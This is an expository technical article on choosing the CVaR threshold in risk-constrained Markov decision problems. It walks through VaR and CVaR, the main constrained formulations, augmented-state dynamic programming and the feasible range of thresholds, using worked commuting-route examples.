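# Choosing a CVaR threshold when minimising expected cost under a risk constraint

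## Expected cost, tail risk and the threshold

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of possible outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Analysts in finance and insurance use it to measure the risk of large losses. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to make sequences of choices) use it to rule out systems that do well on average but occasionally fail badly. A common approach is to set a limit on CVaR, called the threshold, and choose the option with the lowest expected cost among those within the limit. The optimisation does not determine the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

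A driver has three routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes with probability 0.95 and 120 minutes with probability 0.05. Route B takes 28 minutes with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. Route C always takes 40. Route A is the fastest on average, at 25 minutes against 30.2 for B and 40 for C, but it is the only route that sometimes takes two hours. Switching from A to B adds 5.2 minutes to the average journey and limits the longest to 50 minutes. Switching from A to C adds 15 minutes and removes the uncertainty. The probabilities alone don't determine how much extra average time the driver should accept to avoid the bad days. Setting a threshold on CVaR is one way for the driver to express that choice.

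### Cumulative cost and what its average hides

The standard model of choices that follow one another is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the decision-maker finds the system in some state x and takes an action a. The action brings a cost C(x, a), and the system moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) write θ for the policy (strictly, for the parameters that determine it), x⁰ for the starting state, and γ for a discount factor of at most 1 that shrinks later costs. The cumulative cost of a run of T steps is then

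$$\mathcal{G}^\theta(x^0)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,C(x_k,a_k).$$

The three routes form a small MDP with one state (home), three actions and a run that ends after one step. If route A had a junction halfway along where the driver could turn off, the problem would become sequential, and the sensible choice at the junction might depend on how many minutes had already passed. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allows for this by defining a policy, in its most general form, as a map from everything observed so far to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may use the past and may also choose actions at random. Grand-Clément maximises rewards, which is equivalent to minimising costs with the signs changed, and notes that the cumulative total is a random variable. This matters here because even a driver who has settled on route A does not know in the morning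 whether the trip will take 20 minutes or 120.

Most work on MDPs looks for the policy with the lowest expected cumulative cost, $V^\theta(x^0)=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{G}^\theta(x^0)]$. By that standard, two policies with the same expected cost are equally good, even if their costs are spread differently. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a business that decides each day how much stock to buy. Buying a lot maximises expected profit but leads to heavy losses when demand is much lower than expected. A cautious policy buys less and earns less on average.

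Limiting the average cost does not prevent very costly runs either. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a system that runs 100 times, with no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one run in ten costs four times the budget. They found the same pattern in trained systems. On a simulated navigation task with many hazards, CPO, an algorithm that limits expected cost, produced policies with a mean cost of 19 against the same budget of 25, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. The other four algorithms in the comparison exceeded the budget even on average, so CPO was the only one that combined an acceptable mean with a bad tail on this task.

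### Measuring the tail

The simplest description of a tail is value-at-risk (VaR). For a random cost Z and a confidence level α between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z \mid \mathbb{P}(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\},$$

the smallest amount that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α. At α = 0.9 the VaR of route A is 20 minutes, since the trip takes 20 minutes on 95% of days. For B it is 28 and for C it is 40. So by this measure route A is the safest of the three, which is hardly what a driver who dreads the two-hour days has in mind. The figure would still be 20 if the bad days lasted 1,200 minutes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming: VaR gives no handle on the size of the losses beyond it.

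CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, here the worst 10% of days. Route C has a CVaR of 40 because every day is the same. On route B, the worst 10% are exactly the 50-minute days, so the CVaR is 50. On route A, two-hour days make up only 5% of all days, so half of the tail is two-hour days and the other half is 20-minute days. Its CVaR is therefore (120 + 20)/2 = 70.

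CVaR is easy to miscalculate here. Averaging every outcome at or above the VaR of 20 minutes gives 25, the mean of the whole distribution, while averaging only the outcomes strictly above it gives 120. Both shortcuts are correct when costs vary continuously, but on route A the 20-minute outcome has a probability of 0.95, and only 0.05 of that belongs in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev say the correct definition "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR.

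There is also a way to compute CVaR without sorting outcomes into tail and non-tail at all. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that it is the result of a minimisation over one extra number, ν:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

where max(Z − ν, 0) is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or 0 if it does not. The expression is a reference level ν plus the expected excess over that level, multiplied by 1/(1 − α), which is 10 at α = 0.9. Raising ν by a minute adds one minute to the first term and takes ten times the probability of exceeding ν off the second. The increase therefore pays as long as more than 10% of outcomes lie above ν, and it stops paying at the VaR.

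On route A, every trip takes at least 20 minutes, so ν should be at least 20. At ν = 20 the expected excess is 0.05 × 100 = 5 minutes, and the total is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. Raising ν to 30 increases the total to 30 + 45 = 75. On route B, ν = 28 leaves an expected excess of 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 minutes and a total of 28 + 22 = 50. Any ν from 28 to 50 gives the same total, because each minute added to ν reduces ten times the expected excess by one minute. By the theorem, the VaR is the left end of this interval of best values, which is 28. On route C, ν = 40 leaves no excess and the total is 40. The 1999 proof assumed continuous costs, and the 2002 paper extended the theory to cost distributions with jumps, like those of the three routes.

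| Route | Journey time in minutes | Mean | VaR (α = 0.9) | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (probability 0.95) or 120 (0.05) | 25 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 28 (0.9) or 50 (0.1) | 30.2 | 28 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Another argument for CVaR over VaR is that CVaR is coherent. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) introduced this term for measures with four properties that it proposed any sensible measure should have. For costs, they amount to saying that an option that never costs more than another is never riskier, doubling every cost doubles the risk, adding a certain cost of 10 adds 10 to the risk, and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. VaR lacks the last property. Suppose the driver takes route A on three independent days. Each trip has a VaR of 20, so the three VaRs add up to 60. But the chance that all three trips go smoothly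 is only 0.95³, or about 0.857, which is below 0.9, so the VaR of the total is 160. The CVaR of the total is about 167, well under the 210 from adding the three CVaRs of 70. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), which calls CVaR expected shortfall, showed that it is coherent for any distribution of costs, as long as the definition treats jumps in the distribution as carefully as route A required.

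### The constrained problem and its two numbers

Chow and colleagues state the problem, which had a few predecessors, as follows. For a given confidence level α and "cost tolerance" β,

$$\min_\theta V^\theta(x^0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)\big)\le\beta.$$

The problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected cumulative cost among those for which 𝒥 averages at most β over the worst 1 − α share of runs. Here 𝒥 is the cumulative total of a second cost, D(x, a), which may differ from C. For instance, a driver could minimise fuel while limiting the tail of the travel time. In the route example, both costs are measured in minutes. The limit applies to the total for the whole run as judged from the start, and researchers call this version of the measure static CVaR.

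The minimisation formula gives CVaR as the smallest value of the expression over all ν, so any ν that brings the expression to β or below proves that the policy meets the limit. This makes the constraint much easier to handle, because an algorithm can search over θ and ν together and check an ordinary expectation instead of a tail average. With β = 50, ν = 28 proves that route B qualifies, but no ν does the same for route A, whose expression never falls below 70. If the driver sets β = 60 and must choose a single route, A is ruled out, and B is better than C because its expected cost is lower.

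The user chooses both the confidence level α, a probability that determines which outcomes count as bad, and the threshold β, the highest average cost allowed over those outcomes. The effect of a given β depends on α. At α = 0.5, where the tail is the worse half of all days, the CVaR of route A is 30 minutes, lower than B's 32.4 or C's 40. Route A's CVaR rises to 70 at α = 0.9 and 120 at α = 0.95, while B's is 50 at both. A limit of 50 minutes therefore admits route A at α = 0.5 but excludes it at 0.9 and 0.95. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the mean when the tail is the whole distribution and approaches the largest possible cost as the tail shrinks to nothing. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as customary values of α, but β can have no customary values because its units depend on the problem.

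Notation varies between papers, so a number copied from one can mean something different in another. Many authors use α for the tail share, so their α = 0.1 means the worst 10%, which is α = 0.9 in the formulas above. Rigter and colleagues, Tetteh and Fleming, and the 2015 paper by Chow, Tamar and colleagues all do this, although the constrained formulation, of which Chow is also first author, uses α for the confidence level. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) calls the tail share the "confidence level". β is the threshold in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), where ε is the tail share, but it is the confidence level in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) and in the 1999 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev. In the constrained formulation, Chow and colleagues also once describe CVaR as an average over the worst "α-fraction" of losses, although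 their formula divides by 1 − α.

A reader who puts 0.1 into a formula that expects 0.9 averages over the worst 90% of days instead of the worst 10%. Route A's CVaR then comes out as 25.6 minutes instead of 70, so the route wrongly passes a limit of 50. The quickest check is to see what the formula divides the expected excess by. The divisor is 1 − α if α is a confidence level and α if it is a tail share.

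### Two ways to choose badly

Papers on this problem usually assume that the user already knows the threshold. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) studies the one-step version, in which a player picks the option with the lowest average loss subject to a limit on CVaR. The limit is a known number that represents the player's appetite for risk. Rigter and colleagues write that it may be difficult to choose a threshold that is "both feasible, and results in the desired level of risk-aversion". They make this point in one sentence of their related-work survey, without an example, to motivate their own method, which needs no threshold.

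The three routes support both points. No route has a CVaR below 40 minutes, so a limit of 30 can't be met, and a limit of 70 or above changes nothing because route A already meets it. Every limit between 40 and 70 can be met and has some effect, but it may not be the effect the driver wanted. If the driver must again settle on one route, a limit of 50 minutes selects B and a limit of 49 selects C. Tightening the limit by one minute therefore adds 9.8 minutes to the average daily journey, raising it from 30.2 minutes to 40.

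## The papers that introduced CVaR constraints in sequential decisions

The idea of limiting CVaR comes from finance, where an investor makes one decision and then waits for the result. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which circulated in 1999 and appeared in a journal in 2000, minimised the CVaR of a portfolio's losses while requiring a minimum expected return. In *Portfolio Optimization with Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective and Constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) instead maximised the expected return while keeping CVaR under a limit, so the investor had to choose a level of risk rather than a minimum return. A theorem in Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper makes such a limit manageable by letting an optimiser search over the decision and the auxiliary number ν together. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) later cited it in *Algorithms for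 CVaR Optimization in MDPs* to justify the same step for policies.

Unlike a portfolio, which is a single choice, a policy in an MDP governs many choices, each of which can depend on what has happened so far. Early papers on CVaR in MDPs, such as Boda and Filar (2006) and Bäuerle and Ott (2011), minimised CVaR. Borkar and Jain (2010) made it a constraint in the conference paper *Risk-constrained Markov decision processes*, followed by a journal article of the same title (Borkar and Jain, 2014).

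They maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps and keep the CVaR of a total cost at or below a bound, C_α. Reward and cost are separate functions of the state and the action. One of their motivating cases is reinsurance, where a company collects premiums steadily and occasionally has to pay for a catastrophe. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, points out that the method needs a strong separability assumption about the cost of each step. (A function is separable if it splits into parts that each depend on only one of its arguments.)

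The symbols in this work differ from those in the later papers. Bochman's (2024) blog summary, also titled *Risk-constrained Markov decision processes*, describes the algorithm. An inner loop adjusts the value-at-risk β until the total cost exceeds β with probability α, the tail share. An outer loop then adjusts the multiplier λ according to the gap between the current CVaR and the fixed threshold C_α.

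### A limit on variance

A 2013 conference paper by Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh constrains variance rather than CVaR, but it is easy to mistake for part of this line of work because both authors later wrote about CVaR and reused much of the method. The longer version, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, maximises the mean of the discounted return subject to an upper bound on its variance, then does the same for the long-run average reward and its long-run variance. The bound is called α, which adds to the confusion.

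Variance and CVaR constraints can rank options in opposite orders. Suppose the driver could also take a train that needs 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability. Its variance is 225 square minutes, against about 44 for route B, so a variance limit of 100 allows B and rules out the train. But the train never takes more than 40 minutes, so its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 40, against 50 for B. A CVaR limit of 45 therefore allows the train and rules out B. The rankings differ because variance also counts unusually quick journeys as risk, which CVaR ignores.

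The CVaR papers took their treatment of the multiplier λ from earlier work on variance. Tamar and colleagues had kept λ fixed, which sets the weight on variance in advance. In their 2013 paper, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh let the algorithm adjust λ until the policy satisfies the bound, with λ changing more slowly than the policy. The user therefore supplies a bound and the algorithm finds λ. Chow and colleagues call their convergence proof standard and cite the 2013 paper as one of its models.

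### Three formulations with a limit on CVaR

Prashanth's 2014 paper replaces variance with CVaR in a stochastic shortest path problem. A run in such a problem lasts a random number of steps, until the system reaches a zero-cost terminal state that it never leaves. Each step has two costs, g and c, and the aim is to minimise the expected total of g while keeping the CVaR of the total of c at or below a positive threshold K_α. Prashanth gives the example of an investor who wants to move a portfolio to a target mix of assets. The objective is to reach the mix quickly, and the constraint limits the worst losses on the way.

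The convergence argument assumes that every policy reaches the terminal state, that the total of c has a continuous distribution under every policy, and that the policies and step sizes satisfy some technical conditions. It does not assume that a policy meeting K_α exists. The continuity assumption rules out cases like the three routes. Prashanth defines CVaR as the average of the costs at or above the VaR, the shortcut that fails on route A. The theory is sound within its assumptions, but a user with lumpy costs would compare K_α with the wrong number.

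Chow and Ghavamzadeh minimise the expected discounted total of a cost C and require the CVaR of the same total to be at most β, which they call the loss tolerance. The three-route example has this form, since the driver minimises average minutes and limits the CVaR of those same minutes. Runs end at a terminal state, with no fixed maximum length. Unlike Prashanth, they state a feasibility assumption, which is that some policy has a CVaR of at most β.

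Chow and colleagues generalise this problem. Their paper circulated in 2015 and its journal record gives the year 2018, so citations of it carry different dates. It separates the two costs again, with C for the objective and D for the constraint, and it assumes that every run ends within T steps whatever the policy. The feasibility assumption also becomes stricter. Write $H_\alpha(Z,\nu)$ for the expression that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises over ν. Assumption 4, headed "Strict Feasibility", then reads: "There exists a transient policy" $\mu(\cdot|x;\theta)$ such that

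$$H_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0),\nu\big)<\beta.$$

A transient policy spends only a finite expected time in the non-terminal states. H is never smaller than the CVaR and equals it at the best ν, so the assumption means that some policy has a CVaR strictly below β.

The difference between "at most" and "below" matters only when the driver sets β = 40. Route C then meets the limit exactly, and no route or random choice among the routes has a CVaR below 40, so the 2014 assumption holds but Assumption 4 fails. At β = 40.5 both hold. Chow and colleagues need the strict version to guarantee that a local saddle point exists, meaning a combination of policy, ν and λ to which their algorithm can converge.

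Chow and colleagues also treat chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome instead of its average size. The requirement is $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)\ge\alpha)\le\beta$, where α and β swap roles, so that α is now a cost and β a probability. A driver who wants at most a 10% chance of a journey of an hour or more can still take route A, because it takes two hours on only 5% of days. They recommend this type of constraint where there is a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. It would not suit the choice of route, because the driver worries about how long the journey takes on bad days.

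| Paper | Objective (on average) | Constrained quantity | Length of a run | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and Jain | Maximise total reward | CVaR of a separate total cost | Fixed number of steps | C_α |
| Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh | Maximise discounted or average reward | Variance of the reward | Unlimited | α |
| Prashanth | Minimise total of g | CVaR of the total of c | Until the terminal state | K_α |
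| Chow and Ghavamzadeh | Minimise discounted total of C | CVaR of the same total | Until the terminal state | β |
| Chow and colleagues | Minimise discounted total of C | CVaR of the discounted total of D | At most T steps | β |

Discounting affects what the last two thresholds mean. Chow and colleagues discount costs in the CVaR problem because current costs usually matter more in financial and marketing applications. They don't discount in the chance-constrained problem because later dangers often matter as much as present ones. With γ = 0.95, a cost that arrives after 20 steps counts for 36% of its size. A limit of 50 on the discounted total therefore allows runs whose actual cost is well above 50, so a user who thinks in undiscounted units will set β too high.

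### Why the best action depends on the cost so far

Dynamic programming, the standard way of solving an MDP, works backwards from the end. It assigns each state the lowest expected cost still to come and chooses each action by comparing those values. It ignores past costs, which are the same whichever action the decision-maker takes next and so cannot change which action has the lowest expected total.

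This reasoning fails for CVaR, because past costs help determine whether a run ends in the tail. Suppose the driver first has to reach a junction, which takes 10 minutes on 80% of days and 40 minutes on the other 20%. From there, a main road takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability (20 on average), and a side road always takes 22. The driver wants to minimise the average total travel time while keeping its CVaR at α = 0.9 to at most 62 minutes.

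| Choice at the junction | Mean total | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 36 | 70 |
| Always the side road | 38 | 62 |
| Side road after a slow start, main road otherwise | 36.4 | 62 |

The third policy is the best that meets the limit. After a quick start, the total on the main road is at most 40 minutes, far from the tail, so the driver can take this faster road. After a slow start, the main road leads to 70 minutes half the time. The junction and the roads beyond it are the same in both cases, and only the minutes already spent differ.

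Ordinary dynamic programming would choose the main road in both cases, since 20 is less than 22. Replacing the expected remaining time by its CVaR, which is 30 on the main road, would lead to choosing the side road every day and unnecessarily add 1.6 minutes to the average. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) states more generally that dynamic programming cannot optimise VaR or CVaR directly. It traces the usual remedy, adding the total accumulated so far to the state, through papers going back to the 1990s.

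Bochman's account of Borkar and Jain's algorithm already contains this remedy. Their value function depends on the state x and a running cost y, and each step adds the new cost to y. The result that the CVaR papers cite most directly is by Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed, according to Chow and Ghavamzadeh, that an optimal policy for CVaR needs only the current step, the current state and the discounted cost accumulated so far.

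They also showed that this policy need not choose at random. Chow and colleagues repeat that claim for the constrained problem, where it does not hold in general. With a CVaR limit of 60 minutes on the original three routes, the best single route is B, which averages 30.2 minutes. A driver who takes route A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise has a CVaR of 59.6 minutes and a mean of 28.1. Always taking the same route cannot do as well, and because there is only one decision, the driver has no history on which to base the choice instead.

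### The augmented MDP

Chow and colleagues begin with the Lagrangian, which replaces the constraint by a penalty:

$$L(\nu,\theta,\lambda)=V^\theta(x^0)+\lambda\Big(H_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0),\nu\big)-\beta\Big).$$

They look for the policy θ and the number ν that minimise L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that maximises it. To minimise over policies for given ν and λ, they build an augmented MDP whose state is a pair (x, s). The first part is the ordinary state. The second part is an allowance, which starts at ν and shrinks as the constrained cost D accumulates:

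$$s_0=\nu,\qquad s'=\frac{s-D(x,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ keeps the allowance in the units of the current step. If 52 minutes remain after the first step and γ = 0.95, the allowance becomes 52/0.95, or about 54.7 minutes, because each minute in the second step counts for only 0.95 of a minute in the total.

Every step before the end costs C(x, a), as in the original problem. When the run reaches the terminal state, the decision-maker pays an additional cost for any overdraft:

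$$\frac{\lambda\,\max(-s,\,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The repeated divisions by γ cancel the discounting of this last payment. The total discounted cost of a run in the augmented MDP is therefore

$$\mathcal{G}^\theta(x^0)+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\max\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)-\nu,\,0\big).$$

This is a sum of costs along a path, so ordinary dynamic programming applies. Its expected value differs from the Lagrangian only by λ(ν − β), which doesn't depend on the policy.

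In the junction example, with no discounting and ν = 62, the allowance at the junction is 52 minutes after a quick start and 22 after a slow one. With 52 minutes left, even a slow trip on the main road stays within the allowance, so there is no penalty and the main road is better by two minutes on average. With 22 minutes left, the side road uses exactly the allowance, while the main road exceeds it by 8 minutes half the time, which adds ½ × 8 × 10λ = 40λ to its expected cost. The side road is then better when 20 + 40λ > 22, or λ > 0.05. This threshold matches the table, where switching from the third policy to taking the main road every day saves 0.4 minutes on average and adds 8 minutes to the CVaR, a saving of 0.05 minutes per minute of added CVaR.

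β appears nowhere in the augmented MDP. Once ν and λ are fixed, the best policy is the same for every threshold, so β can influence behaviour only through the values of ν and λ that the search arrives at. This makes the multiplier a second way to describe the same choice, with the units of expected cost per unit of CVaR.

The extra state variable, s, adds computation. Chow and colleagues note that, for a fixed ν, s can take only finitely many values, because runs have bounded length and the original MDP is finite. Even so, if each step has two possible costs, 20 steps of discounted costs can produce more than a million different totals. The search also changes ν, which shifts all the values of s, so *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* describes the method as needing a value function over a continuous variable.

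The policies in Prashanth's paper and in the first algorithm by Chow and colleagues depend only on the current state, not the augmented one. With such a policy, the driver at the junction can achieve an expected time of at best 38 minutes under a limit of 62, compared with 36.4 if the driver remembers the first leg. The lowest expected cost for a given β therefore depends on which policies the user allows.

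### The threshold as an input

All of these formulations take the limit as given. It is a constant, C_α, in Borkar and Jain's algorithm, and Prashanth also introduces it as a constant, K_α, alongside the confidence level. Both papers with Chow as first author list the limit, β, as an input to their algorithms, along with the policy class and α. Prashanth and the two Chow papers give no procedure for choosing the limit.

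In an experiment on when to buy goods whose price fluctuates, Chow and colleagues set β = 3 at α = 0.95 and give no reason. In another, on choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, they set β = −0.12, which requires the worst 5% of runs to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks. Their introduction describes this limit as the company's yearly revenue target, fixed in advance. This suggests where a threshold might come from, but they do not show how an annual revenue target becomes 0.12 clicks per visitor.

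Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh come closest to defending the practice in the variance paper. They compare their formulation with exponential utility, an older criterion in which one parameter sets the trade-off between the mean and the variance. They argue that a user will usually find it more natural to know an upper bound on the variance than the ideal trade-off, though they add that each formulation may suit different problems. The argument is stronger for CVaR, because many drivers could say that their bad days should average no more than 50 minutes, while few have an opinion about a variance limit of 100 square minutes.

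Chow and colleagues similarly complain that the parameter of exponential utility is often challenging to select. Replacing it with β gives the user a number in familiar units, but the user can't determine from β alone whether any policy can reach that number or how high the average cost would be. Both depend on the routes, which a driver new to the area may not know when setting the limit.

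## Which thresholds can be met

A decision-maker can satisfy a threshold β only if some policy has a CVaR of β or less. The lowest achievable CVaR is the smallest value that any allowed policy attains,

$$\beta_{\min}=\min_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)\big),$$

and every threshold below it is infeasible. The slack point, β_0, is the CVaR of the policy with the lowest expected cost. A threshold at or above β_0 changes nothing, because the policy that the decision-maker would choose anyway already satisfies it. Thresholds from β_min up to β_0 are binding: a solution exists, and it differs from the unconstrained one. If the objective and the constraint use different costs, β_0 comes from the second cost. A driver who minimises fuel and limits travel time would read it off the travel times of the most economical route.

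For the three routes at α = 0.9, β_min is 40 and β_0 is 70. The zones below apply if the driver must choose a single route.

| Threshold β (minutes) | Zone | Route | Mean (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Infeasible | None | – |
| 40 to just under 50 | Binding | C | 40 |
| 50 to just under 70 | Binding | B | 30.2 |
| 70 or more | Slack | A | 25 |

Choosing routes at random can lower the mean inside the binding zone, but it moves neither end of it.

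A slack constraint does not change the optimal solution. Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, computed trading strategies for an investor with a limit on the CVaR of the final loss. When the limit was loose, they recovered the Merton policy, the textbook strategy for an investor with no limit. When it was binding, the investor held fewer risky assets after losses and kept or increased them after gains.

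Both ends of the binding zone depend on α. At α = 0.95, β_min stays at 40 but β_0 rises to 120. At α = 0.5, both are 30, the CVaR of route A, so there is no binding zone and every threshold either cannot be met or has no effect.

The ends of the binding zone also move with the costs. Suppose roadworks outside the driver's house add 10 minutes to every journey. The CVaRs of the three routes become 80, 60 and 50, so the binding zone now runs from 50 to 80. A limit of 45 minutes, which used to select route C, is now infeasible. A limit of 75, which used to have no effect, now excludes route A. A limit of 50 used to select B and now selects C, so the average journey rises from 30.2 minutes to 50. The roadworks add 10 of the extra 19.8 minutes, and the change of route adds the rest. Raising the limit by 10 minutes would restore the old choice, because the delay is the same on every route. If roadworks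 affected only some routes, the driver would have to recalculate both ends of the zone.

### Finding the lowest achievable CVaR

β_0 is the easier of the two numbers. It takes an ordinary MDP solution, which gives the policy with the lowest expected cost, and then a calculation of that one policy's CVaR.

Rough limits on β_min are also easy to compute. A policy's CVaR is never below its mean cost or above its worst possible cost, so β_min lies between the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves and the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can guarantee. For the three routes these limits are 25 and 40, so the driver can reject a threshold of 24 and accept one of 40 without computing any CVaR. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, notes that researchers had already solved both problems, minimising expected cost and minimising worst-case cost, for undiscounted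 total costs. A threshold of 35 falls between the limits, so the driver has to minimise CVaR to find out whether it can be met.

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to do this. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the problem into a minimisation over the policy and over ν, and the two minimisations can go in either order. Putting ν on the outside gives

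$$\beta_{\min}=\min_\nu\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP on the augmented state, with no intermediate costs and a final cost equal to the overdraft. A deterministic policy can therefore achieve the lowest CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point for a version with rewards. The outer problem is a search over the single number ν.

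For the three routes, the inner problem is to find the route with the smallest expected excess over ν.

| ν | Smallest expected excess (route) | ν + 10 × excess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (A) | 70 |
| 25 | 4.75 (A) | 72.5 |
| 28 | 2.2 (B) | 50 |
| 36 | 1.4 (B) | 50 |
| 40 | 0 (C) | 40 |
| 50 | 0 (B or C) | 50 |

The smallest value in the last column is 40, which is β_min. The column falls to 70 at ν = 20, rises, falls to 50, stays there while ν increases by about 11 minutes, and then drops to 40. A search that starts at ν = 15 and moves upwards until the value begins to rise would therefore stop at 20 and return 70 as the lowest achievable CVaR. This could not happen with a single fixed policy, because the expression would be convex in ν, but here the best policy changes with ν.

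Bäuerle and Ott describe the practical computation as "quite hard" because each value of ν requires solving an MDP and the function of ν is in general not convex. Its slope is at most (2 − α)/(1 − α) in absolute value, which is 11 at α = 0.9. On a grid with one-minute steps, the true minimum is therefore at most 5.5 minutes below the best grid value. Steps of a tenth of a minute reduce this maximum error to 0.55 minutes but need about 1,200 values of ν to cover the range from 0 to 120.

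More recent methods avoid solving a separate MDP for each value of ν. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses one learned table that covers every state and every allowance on a grid, then loops over the possible starting allowances and keeps the best. This makes the search over ν trivial, and most of the computation goes into filling the table, which has an extra dimension for the allowance.

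Bäuerle and Ott also worked through a casino example in which the lowest achievable CVaR changes a lot with α. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. Before each game the gambler bets any whole number of units up to the current capital. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected final capital but loses everything about two times in three. Bäuerle and Ott computed the CVaR-optimal policy for twelve values of α and simulated each policy 100,000 times. Under these policies, the worst runs ended with an average of 12.31 units at α = 0.492, 6.50 at α = 0.8145 and 5.36 at α = 0.9205. At α = 0.975 the optimal policy was never to bet, which leaves exactly 5 units. A requirement that the worst runs end with at least 6 units on average can therefore be met at α = 0.8145 but not at α = 0.9205.

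### A shortcut that reports too low a number

To reduce computation, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow et al., 2015) minimises CVaR without tracking the running cost. It instead tracks the share of the remaining outcomes that belongs to the tail, which always lies between 0 and 1.

In the junction example of the previous section, a slow first leg happens on 20% of days. If the driver always takes the main road, the worst 10% of all days are the worst half of the slow-start days. The tail share is 0.1 at home, 0.5 at the junction after a slow start, and 0 after a quick one. The CVaR at home is therefore the CVaR of the slow-start days at a tail share of 0.5, which is 70 minutes. For any fixed policy, a theorem by Pflug and Pichler gives the current CVaR as a weighted average of CVaRs at the next states, each with its own tail share. The weights come from dividing the tail among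 the next states in the way that makes this average as large as possible.

Chow and colleagues turned this into a method for finding the best policy. Writing y for the tail share and ξ(x′) for the factor by which it changes on the way to state x′, their equation is

$$V(x,y)=\min_a\Big[C(x,a)+\gamma\max_{\xi}\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,\xi(x')\,V\big(x',\,y\,\xi(x')\big)\Big],$$

where each ξ(x′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the products P(x′|x, a) ξ(x′) add up to 1. They solved it on a grid of values of y with interpolation between them, and claimed that the result approaches the true optimum as the grid becomes finer. For someone choosing a threshold this would be very convenient, because V(x⁰, y) would be β_min for every tail share y, all from one computation.

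Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted the claim with a small counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Their example uses rewards. The version here changes the signs to give costs, then adds 100 to each cost, which raises every CVaR by 100. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always costs 90. In state 1 the decision-maker chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The confidence level is 0.5, so the tail is the worse half of all runs.

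With the certain cost, the worse half consists of the runs that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 100. With the gamble, the worse half consists of the 20% of runs that cost 150 and another 30% of runs that cost 90, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. Choosing at random between the two actions does not bring the CVaR below 100, so β_min is 100.

The decomposition instead implies that a CVaR of 96 is achievable, so a threshold of 98 appears feasible even though no policy meets it. The opponent assigns a fraction z of the tail to state 1 and the rest to state 2. In this example, the tail then contains the worst fraction z of the runs from state 1. For each z, the method uses the action in state 1 that gives the lower total. Up to z = 0.6 this is the certain cost, with a total of 90 + 10z. Beyond 0.6 it is the gamble, with a total of 150 − 90z. The opponent maximises the total at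 z = 0.6, where both expressions equal 96.

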